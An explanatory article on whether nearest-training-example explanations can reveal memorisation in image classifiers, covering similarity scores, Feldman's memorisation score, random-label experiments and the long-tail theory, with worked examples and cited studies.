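# Can Nearest-Training-Example Explanations Show Whether a Classifier Has Memorised Its Data?

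## Explaining a prediction by its closest training example

A nearest-training-example explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by showing the user the item of training data that scores as most relevant to the input. Researchers also call the approach similarity-based, case-based or example-based explanation. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. The approach appeals largely because users can look at an example instead of a formula. It is harder to tell whether the example also shows how the model arrived at its prediction, and in particular whether the model recalled one stored item or applied something it had learned from many.

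The models are mostly classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might sort photographs of animals into cats, dogs and frogs. Its training set is a collection of labelled photographs, say 20,000 of each animal. Its engineers keep another batch, the held-out set, out of training and use it afterwards to check how well the classifier labels new photographs. The classifier is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. For each photograph it outputs a probability for each label, and its prediction is the label with the highest probability.

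Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.11 if the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it assigns 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss on an example changes as each parameter changes. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps against the gradient, which lowers the average loss.

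Each layer between the network's input pixels and its output probabilities turns the photograph into a new list of numbers, called the photograph's hidden representation at that layer. Two photographs with almost no pixels in common can have nearly the same representation in the last hidden layer, just before the output.

### The definition

Suppose a user submits a photograph of a grey cat on a windowsill and the network predicts "cat". This photograph is the query, the input whose prediction needs explaining. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, give the definition that this literature shares in substance. Write a training example as a pair $z = (x, y)$ of photograph and label, the training set as $\mathcal{D}$, and the query as $z_q = (x_q, \hat{y}_q)$, where $\hat{y}_q$ is the label that the classifier predicted. A relevance score $R$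 takes the query and a training example and returns a number. The explanation is then the training example

$$\bar{z} = \arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{D}} R(z_q, z),$$

or the top $k$ examples, if the user wants more than one. For the windowsill cat it might be another grey cat, this one on a sofa, with the implied message that the new photograph is a cat because a similar one in the training set was.

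Some example in a finite training set always has the highest score, so the method returns an example for every query, even an image of random noise. The returned example is therefore not evidence of anything until one knows what $R$ measures and how high the example scored.

### The scores

Hanawa and colleagues sort the scores into those that compare examples directly and those that compare their gradients. For the direct comparisons, let $\phi(z)$ be a vector describing the example $z$. It can be the raw pixels, the last hidden representation, or the concatenated representations of all the layers. For the gradient scores, let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the trained parameters.

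| Score | $R(z, z')$ | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | $-\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2$ | a short distance between the two lists |
| Cosine | $\dfrac{\langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle}{\lVert \phi(z) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(z') \rVert}$ | a small angle, whatever the lengths |
| Dot product | $\langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle$ | a small angle or great length |
| Gradient dot product | $\langle g_z, g_{z'} \rangle$ | gradients that point the same way and are large |
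| Gradient cosine | $\dfrac{\langle g_z, g_{z'} \rangle}{\lVert g_z \rVert \, \lVert g_{z'} \rVert}$ | gradients that point the same way |

The choice of similarity measure can change which training example counts as closest, even though the formulas look similar. Suppose the query's representation is $(1, 0)$ and two training examples have representations $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(5, 5)$. Euclidean distance picks the first, and so does cosine similarity, at 0.99 against 0.71. The dot product picks the second, at 5 against 0.9, only because its vector is longer.

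The choice of $\phi$ matters even more. If $\phi$ is the raw pixels, the calculation doesn't use the trained network at all, so it returns the same sofa cat for every classifier trained on these photographs, and even for an untrained network with random parameters. For this reason, Hanawa and colleagues include the pixel scores only as naive baselines.

The gradient scores use the parameters and the labels as well. What they reward is easiest to see in the network's final layer, where the gradient has a simple form. Write $h$ for the last hidden representation, $p$ for the list of label probabilities, and $e_y$ for the list with a 1 at label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. For two examples, the dot product of their final-layer gradients works out as

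$$\langle p - e_y,\; p' - e_{y'} \rangle \cdot \langle h, h' \rangle.$$

The right-hand factor is the ordinary similarity between the two examples' representations. The left-hand factor compares the network's errors on the two examples. It is never negative when the labels agree, and with two classes it is never positive when they differ. It shrinks towards zero when the network fits either example almost perfectly, so the gradient dot product gives low scores to well-fitted examples, however similar they are. The cosine version removes the effect of gradient size by dividing by it.

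The influence function instead estimates how the model would change if one training example counted for slightly more during training. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace this idea to classical regression, where statisticians have long measured how much a fitted line shifts when they delete one data point. Deleting each example in turn and retraining takes far too much computation for a large network. Koh and Liang therefore proposed in 2017 to calculate the effect of an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, which needs no retraining. The effect on the query's loss serves as the relevance score, so the sofa cat ranks high if giving it more weight would noticeably change the network's loss on the windowsill cat. None of the scores in the table estimates the result of changing the training set, although the gradient dot product comes fairly close,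 since it is the influence function without the correction for the curvature of the loss.

### Where the idea came from, and why people like it

A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier keeps the whole training set, finds the $k$ stored examples closest to the query, and returns their most common label. Showing those $k$ examples therefore fully explains the prediction. Neural networks and decision trees do not work this way, but Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed explaining these models' predictions by example too. Their method uses the trained model as a distance measure and finds the training cases closest to the new case. They had medicine in mind, where medical training and practice are already based on cases.

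*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes the system in more detail. The network predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction, the system compared the patient's hidden-layer activations with those of every training patient by Euclidean distance, which is the first line of the table with a hidden representation as $\phi$. The 1999 paper gave no detailed results on how well this worked and did not test it with users, but it became the standard citation. Keane and Kenny think that a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology deserves the citation at least as much. At about the same time, that group compared input features instead, weighted by their importance to the network. One of its weighting methods set a feature to zero, measured how much the prediction changed, and averaged the change over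 the training set.

Keane and Kenny call such pairings twin systems, which they define as a network and a case retriever running as separate modules on the same data. The retriever explains the network's prediction but plays no part in producing it.

The usual reason given for people liking these explanations is that people reason from precedent themselves. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, cite psychological work supporting this, and add that a real training example is at least guaranteed to be plausible, unlike an artificially generated one. Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020) tested the preference directly in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare explanation methods for image, text, audio and sensor data. The workers preferred examples for every task except judging the sentiment of a text, where they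 preferred a method that marks up the words of the input.

The evidence for this approach is limited, though. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, found 34 papers that described true twin systems, and counted fewer than five adequate user tests among all the papers they examined. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, had already warned that showing users only the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, partly because a user may not see why the case is relevant. Poché and colleagues give an example in which a user sees two red, round objects and attributes the match to their colour, when the model was responding to their shape.

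*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) selects training examples that are typical of the predicted class, rather than simply the nearest ones, to help non-experts catch the classifier's mistakes. On a sample of 100 test images, half of them misclassified, its examples were further from the query than plain nearest neighbours were, with a mean distance of 6.87 compared with 4.92. The greater distance may well be acceptable to a user who has to judge whether a label is right, but typical examples are less suitable for finding out whether the classifier relied on one particular photograph, because a typical cat would look relevant either way. User preference is limited as evidence for the same reason, since people can find an example convincing whether or not the network used it.

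### Similar, or responsible?

A user shown the nearest training example may conclude that the model represents it and the input similarly, and that the example caused the prediction. The second conclusion means that without that example in training, the model would have made a different prediction or at least been less confident. Distances between hidden representations are evidence about similarity, but they don't establish whether the example caused the prediction.

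Keane and Kenny reproduce a case in which a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The image's nearest neighbours in the hidden representation are training images that look like sixes but are labelled 0. The bad labels probably caused the mistake, but the retrieval shows only that the network places the query near those images. To establish the cause, someone would have to correct the labels, retrain the network, and check whether it now classifies the digit as a 6.

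A training example can also match the query perfectly without affecting the prediction. Brandsæter and Glad point out that if a training set contains an example twice, deleting one copy will leave many kinds of model unchanged, while deleting both can change them a great deal. In such models, if the training set contains two identical photographs of the windowsill cat, both match the query perfectly, but deleting only one makes no difference to the prediction.

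Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which presents Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that retrieves training text similar to whatever it has just generated. It is not an image classifier, but its retrieval step fits the definition above. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", they claim only that the model represents the retrieved text similarly to its output, and explicitly do not claim that the text influenced the output. They note that testing for influence would mean approximating the effect of retraining the model on different data.

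Even the modest claim needs some care here. Madsen and colleagues hold that retrieval is meaningful if the similarity scores reflect the model's own representation, which is guaranteed when retrieval and prediction use the same encoder. In Steerling-8B as built, a different, smaller model produced the representations of the roughly 11 billion stored passages. A separately trained projection converts Steerling's internal vector into that model's space before the search. A close match therefore means that two texts are close in the smaller model's space, after a conversion that may lose information. The paper acknowledges this and describes the result as a scalable proxy for influence, not a faithful or causal account. Still, it introduces the feature with the question of which training examples are "most influential", which shows how hard it is to avoid the causal reading.

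### Two classifiers with the same neighbour

Two very different classifiers could be built from the 60,000 animal photographs. The first stores every photograph and gives each query the label of the stored photograph whose pixels are closest. The second has learned regularities in ears, muzzles and fur that thousands of photographs support, so removing any few of those photographs would change nothing. Both label the windowsill cat "cat", and for both the nearest training example by pixel distance is the sofa cat. The first classifier did copy its label from that photograph, but for the second the photograph is only one that happens to look similar.

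Comparing hidden representations takes the network into account, but the difficulty remains. Any network that fits its training labels must represent cats and dogs differently enough in its last hidden layer for a simple final step to separate them. It can do this by learning what cats have in common or, given enough parameters, by memorising individual photographs. Either way, a query whose representation falls among those of the cats will have a cat as its nearest neighbour.

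The two imaginary classifiers respond differently to changes in the training data, and relabelling the sofa cat shows this more clearly than deleting it. Deleting it makes the lookup program use the next closest photograph, which in a training set full of cats is quite likely another cat, so the prediction probably stays the same. Relabelling it as a dog makes the lookup program always call the windowsill cat a dog. The classifier with learned structure hardly changes, because it also learned from 19,999 correctly labelled cats. Real networks may well do some of each, with more lookup on some inputs than on others, so the useful question is how much they rely on lookup.

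The explanation can distinguish the two only if part of it depends on whether the network trained on the displayed photograph, and not only on what the photograph looks like. Testing this requires a reference model, a second network built in the same way but trained on the 59,999 photographs that remain without the sofa cat. The sofa cat stays in the pool from which the explanation may choose. If the reference model also ranks it first for the windowsill cat, training on it was not needed to produce the match, so the match is not evidence of recall. If its rank or score falls sharply, the original match may have depended on training on that photograph. The memorisation score applies the same with-and-without comparison to predicted labels instead of neighbours. Both comparisons need more than one pair of networks because, as Madsen and colleagues note, two models of indistinguishable accuracy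 can give contradictory attributions for the same input.

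## What it means for a classifier to memorise an example

The formal definition of the memorisation score comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, who knew of no earlier one. Write $T$ for the training procedure, $h$ for the classifier it produces, and $\mathcal{D}^{\setminus i}$ for the training set without its $i$-th example $(x_i, y_i)$. The score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(T, \mathcal{D}, i) = \Pr_{h \sim T(\mathcal{D})}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim T(\mathcal{D}^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

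The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, for example in its starting parameters. Suppose an engineer trains 100 networks on all 60,000 animal photographs, and 98 of them label a picture of a hairless cat "cat". She trains 100 more without that picture, and only 30 label it correctly. The picture's score is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. Feldman treats a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5. An ordinary grey tabby would score close to zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other 19,999 cats.

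The score concerns only the label, so a network can have a high score on the hairless cat without storing the information needed to reconstruct the picture.

### Fitting, overfitting and lookup

A network fits an example when it gives the example its training label. Fit depends only on the first probability in the formula, so a network can fit its whole training set and still have a memorisation score near zero for most of the examples.

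Overfitting usually means that a model as a whole follows its training data so closely that it does worse on new inputs. Averaged over the training set, the score's first probability is the training accuracy, and its second is the accuracy on examples left out of training. In expectation, the average score therefore equals the error on new examples minus the error on training examples. (Feldman's lemma has these two terms the other way round, which looks like a slip.) A network with 100% accuracy on its training set and 85% on new photographs has an average score of about 0.15. This doesn't show that the network has overfitted, because every training procedure that memorises less might do worse on new photographs.

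The score does not measure mechanisms such as lookup. Suppose a one-nearest-neighbour classifier stores six training points on a line, with label A at 1, 2 and 3 and label B at 4.1, 8 and 9. Each stored point is at distance zero from itself, so the classifier gives it its own label. The scores therefore depend on how the classifier labels each point once that point is removed.

| Point | Label | Nearest point after removal | Label it then gets | Score |
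|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | A | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 or 3 | A | 0 |
| 3 | A | 2 (4.1 is slightly further away) | A | 0 |
| 4.1 | B | 3 | A | 1 |
| 8 | B | 9 | B | 0 |
| 9 | B | 8 | B | 0 |

This classifier only does lookup, yet five of its six points have a score of zero. A low score means only that other examples would have produced the same label.

A high score doesn't show that a classifier works by lookup either. A second classifier could store only one number, a cutoff halfway between the largest A and the smallest B, and label everything below it A. With all six points, the cutoff is 3.55. Without 4.1, it moves to 5.5, so the classifier labels 4.1 as A and that point scores 1. Removing any other point leaves that point's label unchanged, so the other scores are all 0. The two classifiers have the same six scores and agree on every possible query, although only the first stores the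 training set.

### Networks can fit random labels

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made memorisation a central topic before the score existed. It replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% and 85.75%. By the averaging rule above, the average memorisation score is about 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with true labels. Training accuracy is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

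Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the remaining signal in the data while also memorising the random labels.

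Until then, the usual explanation for why networks do well on new data was that limited capacity or regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated solutions) prevents them from memorising. These networks plainly had the capacity to memorise, and regularisation did not reliably stop them. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of random labels with regularisation switched on, although a different network, AlexNet, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels under one common form of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a fair current reading, which is that the result shows bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak to explain why deep networks generalise, not that the networks cannot generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the contrast between the two kinds of label as a puzzle.

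A network can learn random labels by rote, but Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, found that it learns true labels differently. They generated images that one network assigned strongly to a given class, then checked whether a second network responded in the same way. Networks trained on true labels agreed closely, even across architectures, while networks trained on random labels disagreed even when they differed only in their random starting parameters. The same data always produces the same nearest-neighbour classifier, so the networks trained on random labels were not simply acting as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

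Networks trained on random labels can learn more than the individual examples. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments that first trained networks on randomly labelled images and then continued training on new ones. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it. The networks had learned properties of the images that carried over, even though the labels were unrelated to what the images showed.

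### Stored tables that generalise

In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) asked how much a system could learn if it could only memorise. The task was to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images, with each pixel reduced to black or white. A single table with a row for every possible image would need $2^{784}$ rows, nearly all of them empty.

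He built layers of small tables instead. Each table reads $k$ bits, chosen at random from the pixels or from the previous layer's outputs, and has one row for each of the $2^k$ possible patterns. Training counts how often each pattern occurs with each label, without gradients or search. For each pattern, the table then outputs the more common label, breaking ties at random. The network had five layers of 1,024 tables and a final table that gave the answer.

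| Bits read by each table | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The size of the tables explains most of this pattern. An 8-bit table has 256 rows for 60,000 images, so each row pools about 234 images on average, and removing one image seldom changes the majority. The table stores counts, but its outputs depend on many examples, which is what learned structure means. A 16-bit table has 65,536 rows, which is more than the number of images. Many rows can therefore hold only one or two images. Test accuracy falls to 0.66, and the average memorisation score rises to about 0.34.

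Chatterjee also drew a warning from the columns for random labels. The tables fit real labels much more easily than random ones, needing 12 bits to fit random labels roughly as well as 4 bits fit real ones. A neural network that shows the same difference could therefore still be memorising the real data by brute force. The warning also applies to some degree to Gu and Tresp's comparison.

His comparison also included one-nearest-neighbour, which scored 1.00 on the training images and 0.97 on the test images, so its average memorisation score is about 0.03. The six-point result therefore also holds on 60,000 images. A classifier that only copies the label of its closest stored example can have almost no memorisation by Feldman's measure.

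### The long-tail argument

Feldman mainly wanted to explain why the most accurate methods memorise at all. If fitting mislabelled and very unusual examples didn't improve accuracy, engineers tuning for accuracy should have ended up with methods that skip them. He starts by assuming that each class is a mixture of many subpopulations whose frequencies have a long tail. Many cat photographs show cats on sofas, for example, but there are also a great many rare kinds, such as photographs of hairless cats.

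He then assumes that a learner often can't label members of a subpopulation correctly until it has seen at least one of them. This is plausible for hairless cats, which lack the fur that other cats have.

The argument also requires that the label of one member carry over to the rest of its subpopulation, a property Feldman calls coupling. An exact photograph almost never recurs, so one could alter a classifier to misclassify exactly its training images without making it less accurate on new ones. Fitting a training image therefore improves accuracy on new images only if the effect spreads to similar ones. Coupling clearly holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers when subpopulations form tight clusters, and Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers under strong conditions. For deep networks he argues by analogy with those two cases.

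When the data has a long tail of rare subpopulations, many of them contribute exactly one example to a training set of $n$ examples. Learning the label of such a subpopulation reduces the error by about $1/n$ if it makes up about $1/n$ of all data, but by almost nothing if it is far rarer. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it can only memorise the useful examples by memorising the useless ones too.

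The theorem puts a price on refusing. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and define

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

which is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Any procedure's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus $\tau_1$ times the expected number of these single examples that it fails to fit. Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to $1/i$, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With two classes, a procedure that merely guesses on them gets half wrong, and pays $0.17 \times 0.5 \times 0.47$, or about 4 percentage points of extra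 error. The best possible error in this setting is 8.5%, so that's a large penalty.

The argument also applies to doubtful labels, provided the given label is more likely to be right than any alternative. It does not apply to an ordinary tabby labelled "dog", because thousands of other tabbies contradict that label. The learner has no need to memorise it, and doing so can do harm. The penalty for not memorising also nearly disappears if every subpopulation has a frequency well above or well below $1/n$. Whether memorising helps therefore depends partly on the data.

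On the line of six points, the single example is 4.1. The boundary between A and B is at 3.55 with it and at 5.5 without it, so every query between those values takes its label from that point. Memorising 4.1 helps the classifier label inputs around 5 correctly if they really are B, but causes errors if the example's label was wrong.

### Measuring it on real images

Feldman and Zhang (2020) set out to test the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Computing scores directly from the definition requires retraining a separate set of networks for every example, which would mean millions of training runs to score 50,000 examples with a standard deviation of 0.1. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the training set. Each example is then in the training data of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest, so the same networks can be used to estimate every example's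 score. The estimated score is the share of networks trained with the example that label it correctly, minus the share of networks trained without it that label it correctly.

They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. By their error bound, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 networks and 0.05 with 2,000. The scores are estimated for training on 70% of the data and are probably slightly higher than they would be for the full dataset. With less data, a network has fewer similar examples from which to learn each example's label.

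On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 examples scored 0.25 or more, over a third of the training set. MNIST had few high-scoring examples, as expected for a dataset with many examples per class and little variety. Examples scoring near zero looked typical, while those scoring near one were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang tested whether the memorised examples were useful by removing them and retraining. Removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of examples at random. The difference is modest, but if the examples with high scores were mostly junk, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

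This result alone doesn't confirm the long-tail theory, because the highly scored examples might just be informative ones near the boundary between classes, which improve predictions across the whole test set. The theory predicts more specifically that each memorised example should help with particular test examples. Feldman and Zhang therefore estimated the influence of every training example on every test example, using the same with-and-without comparison. They kept pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct prediction on the test example by at least 0.15.

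| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100 they then removed all the training images that appeared in these pairs. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Nearly all the benefit of these memorised examples was therefore on the test images paired with them. This result is the paper's strongest evidence for the theory.

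An influence of 0.15 means that 15 more networks in every 100 get the test image right when the training image is included, so most of these training images change the prediction in only some networks. Pairs with influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-copies or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But over 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series. The selection of pairs is also somewhat noisy. When Feldman and Zhang ran it twice on CIFAR-100, about 82% of the pairs found in each run also appeared in the other.

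One further experiment bears directly on nearest-training-example explanations. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its last hidden representation, and retrained only the final layer on the random 70% subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples with scores of 0.25 or more, where full retraining had found 18,099. The frozen representation had already learned from every example, and had moved the memorised ones close to others of their class. A hairless cat that the network memorised would thus probably sit among ordinary cats in that layer, and its neighbours there would give no hint that its label had needed memorising. (Cheaper estimates of the score exist, with problems of their own.)

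### When memorisation harms

Arpit and colleagues raised an early objection in 2017. They found that some regularisation techniques make networks worse at fitting random labels without much affecting test accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not need memorisation. Feldman replies that almost all of those regularised networks still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly, even though their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they had memorised many of the real labels. The techniques limited how much a network could memorise when the labels were random, but did not prevent this more ordinary memorisation.

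In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) intervened more directly. They gave every training image a second, random label unrelated to the task, and trained one extra layer to predict it from the network's last hidden representation. The extra layer can succeed only if the representation carries information specific to individual images. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, but it failed when the rest of the network was untrained. Becker and colleagues then added a penalty to discourage representations from which the random labels could be predicted.

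On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and lowered training accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the extra layer's performance to chance and left training accuracy unchanged, but test accuracy fell. Becker and colleagues suggest that sampling explains the difference, because memorisation helps when the data includes too few examples of some kinds of input. This remains a hypothesis, because the two experiments used different datasets and architectures.

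The CIFAR-100 result also shows that two measures of memorisation can move in opposite directions. Training accuracy held steady while test accuracy fell, and this wider gap means that the average memorisation score in Feldman's sense must have risen. But by Becker and colleagues' measure, memorisation almost disappeared. Anyone claiming that a technique "reduces memorisation" therefore needs to specify which kind.

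*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes one way that memorising does damage. If nearly all the cats in a training set are on sofas, a network can learn to recognise sofas and memorise the few cats photographed outdoors. Its training loss is then close to zero, so little training signal remains to teach it what cats look like, and it will fail on new photos of outdoor cats. The memorised examples are the ones that could have taught it not to rely on sofas. The paper accepts that memorisation can be beneficial or even essential on other data.

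*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) studies linear models that fit their training data almost exactly, although many features appear in it only once or a few times. Memorising these rare features helped the models with new inputs that combined them. But the error on a rare feature was roughly proportional to the noise in the data, which makes sense because a model that has seen a feature only once also learns any error in that observation.

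Suppressing memorisation also increases a classifier's error, and by more for some groups than for others. Feldman calculates the increase for a procedure whose memorisation scores may not exceed 0.5, on a ten-class problem with 5,000 subpopulations. The extra error is about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 training examples and about 3.5 with 10,000. If the two sets of examples came from two groups of people in one dataset, error would increase more than twice as much for the smaller group.

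*APEX* (2026) stresses that the long tail contains both valid but unusual examples and noisy ones, and that how memorisation affects generalisation depends on which kind a network has memorised. The score does not distinguish between them, so a correctly labelled photograph of a hairless cat and a blurred photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" can both score 0.9, although only memorising the first is likely to help the network classify new photographs.

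## When a query is returned as its own closest match

Suppose an engineer submits the training photograph of the hairless cat, and the explanation returns that same photograph as the closest match. Under Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, this self-match is not evidence that the network has memorised the picture, because the photograph would have come back whatever the network had learned. Under other scores, a photograph can fail to match itself, and the value of a self-match as evidence depends on what would make it fail.

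### Distance and cosine guarantee the match

A network that involves no randomness computes the same hidden representation every time it processes the same photograph. If the query is the training example $z_i$, then $\phi(z_q) = \phi(z_i)$, and its Euclidean score against itself is

$$-\lVert \phi(z_q) - \phi(z_i) \rVert^2 = 0.$$

A squared distance is never negative, so no other training example can score above zero. The photograph therefore ranks first, unless another example has the same representation and ties with it.

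The argument doesn't depend on training. It holds for a network that labels every training photograph correctly, for one that learned random labels, and for one whose parameters still have their random starting values. It also holds for raw pixels. Cosine similarity gives the same result, because any nonzero vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, which is the maximum. Ties are slightly more likely, since every vector that points in the same direction also scores 1, whatever its length.

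The model randomisation test, a standard check on relevance scores, doesn't catch this. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training examples once with a trained network and once with a randomly initialised one, and a score passed if the two rankings had little in common. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity on the last hidden layer both passed, but the queries were held-out examples. For a query from the training set, the two rankings can differ in every place except the top one, which is the only place most users see.

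A distance-based search occasionally fails to return a training example as its own closest match. This can happen if an engineer compares the query with stored representations of randomly cropped training photographs, or uses a fast search that only approximates the nearest neighbour. These failures come from the retrieval software and are no more informative about memorisation than successful matches.

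### What would make a self-match evidence

Write $S$ for "the query is its own closest match" and $M$ for "the network has memorised this example". Bayes' rule gives the odds of memorisation after seeing a self-match:

$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(\text{not } M \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}.$$

The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio. When closeness is measured by distance, both of its probabilities are 1 (barring ties), so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An engineer who thought there was a 30% chance that the network had memorised the hairless cat should still put the chance at 30% after seeing the self-match.

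A self-match is evidence of memorisation only if it occurs more often for examples the network has memorised than for those it has not. It is uninformative if both groups match themselves equally often, including when every example does. If 60% of memorised examples match themselves and only 15% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a self-match raises the engineer's probability of memorisation from 30% to about 63%.

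A self-match proves that the photograph was in the training set, because the explanation can only return training examples. This matters a great deal for privacy, but it doesn't show that the network memorised the photograph. A training photograph of an ordinary grey tabby can also match itself, even if the network learned to label it from thousands of other cats.

### Long vectors win dot products

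The dot product is the simplest score under which a training example can fail to be returned as its own closest match. Suppose two training examples have hidden representations $h_1 = (1, 0)$ and $h_2 = (3, 0.5)$, and the first is the query.

| Score | $h_1$ against itself | $h_1$ against $h_2$ | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (minus squared distance) | 0 | −4.25 | $h_1$ |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.986 | $h_1$ |
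| Dot product | 1 | 3 | $h_2$ |

The two vectors point in nearly the same direction, but $h_2$ is about three times as long, and the dot product multiplies the cosine by both lengths. In general, example $i$ fails to match itself whenever the training set contains some example $j$ with

$$\lVert h_j \rVert \cos(h_i, h_j) > \lVert h_i \rVert.$$

This is a special case of an inequality that Hanawa and colleagues use to explain why dot products return unsuitable examples. The longest vector in the training set is always its own closest match, because no cosine exceeds 1. A shorter vector is its own closest match only if no other example has a larger component in its direction.

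So whether a self-match under the dot product is evidence of memorisation depends on what makes a representation long. A network's final layer multiplies the representation by fixed weights, so lengthening a representation that already favours "cat" usually makes the network more confident that the photograph shows a cat. The examples that match themselves may therefore often be the ones the network classifies most easily, which are poor candidates for memorisation. If so, the likelihood ratio would be below 1, and a self-match would be weak evidence against memorisation.

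### The query's label matters for gradients

Gradient-based scores also depend on labels. The query's gradient is computed using the label the network predicted, while the stored training example's gradient uses the label from the dataset. If the labels match, the two gradients are identical and their cosine is 1, so the self-match is as certain as it was when matching by distance.

If the network gets the training example wrong, the two gradients differ. The hidden representation is the same for both, so in the final layer the gradient cosine is simply the cosine between the two error vectors, $p - e_{\hat{y}}$ and $p - e_y$. Their dot product is

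$$\langle p - e_{\hat{y}},\; p - e_y \rangle = \lVert p \rVert^2 - p_{\hat{y}} - p_y.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed the largest of them, which is $p_{\hat{y}}$. The expression is therefore at most $-p_y$, which is negative, so a misclassified training example always has a negative gradient cosine with itself.

With only two labels, the result is more extreme. Suppose the network assigns the hairless cat probabilities of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". The query's error, calculated with the predicted label "dog", is $(0.3, -0.3)$. The stored example's error, calculated with its true label, is $(-0.7, 0.7)$. The two errors point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 and the photograph comes last in its own ranking.

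A self-match under this score therefore shows little more than that the network gives the example its training label, which training accuracy already measures. A network can fit an example without memorising it. Suppose the network fits every example it has memorised and 97% of the rest. A self-match is then only about 1.03 times (1/0.97) as likely for a memorised example as for any other. A failed self-match is more informative, because a network that gets an example's label wrong can't have memorised that label.

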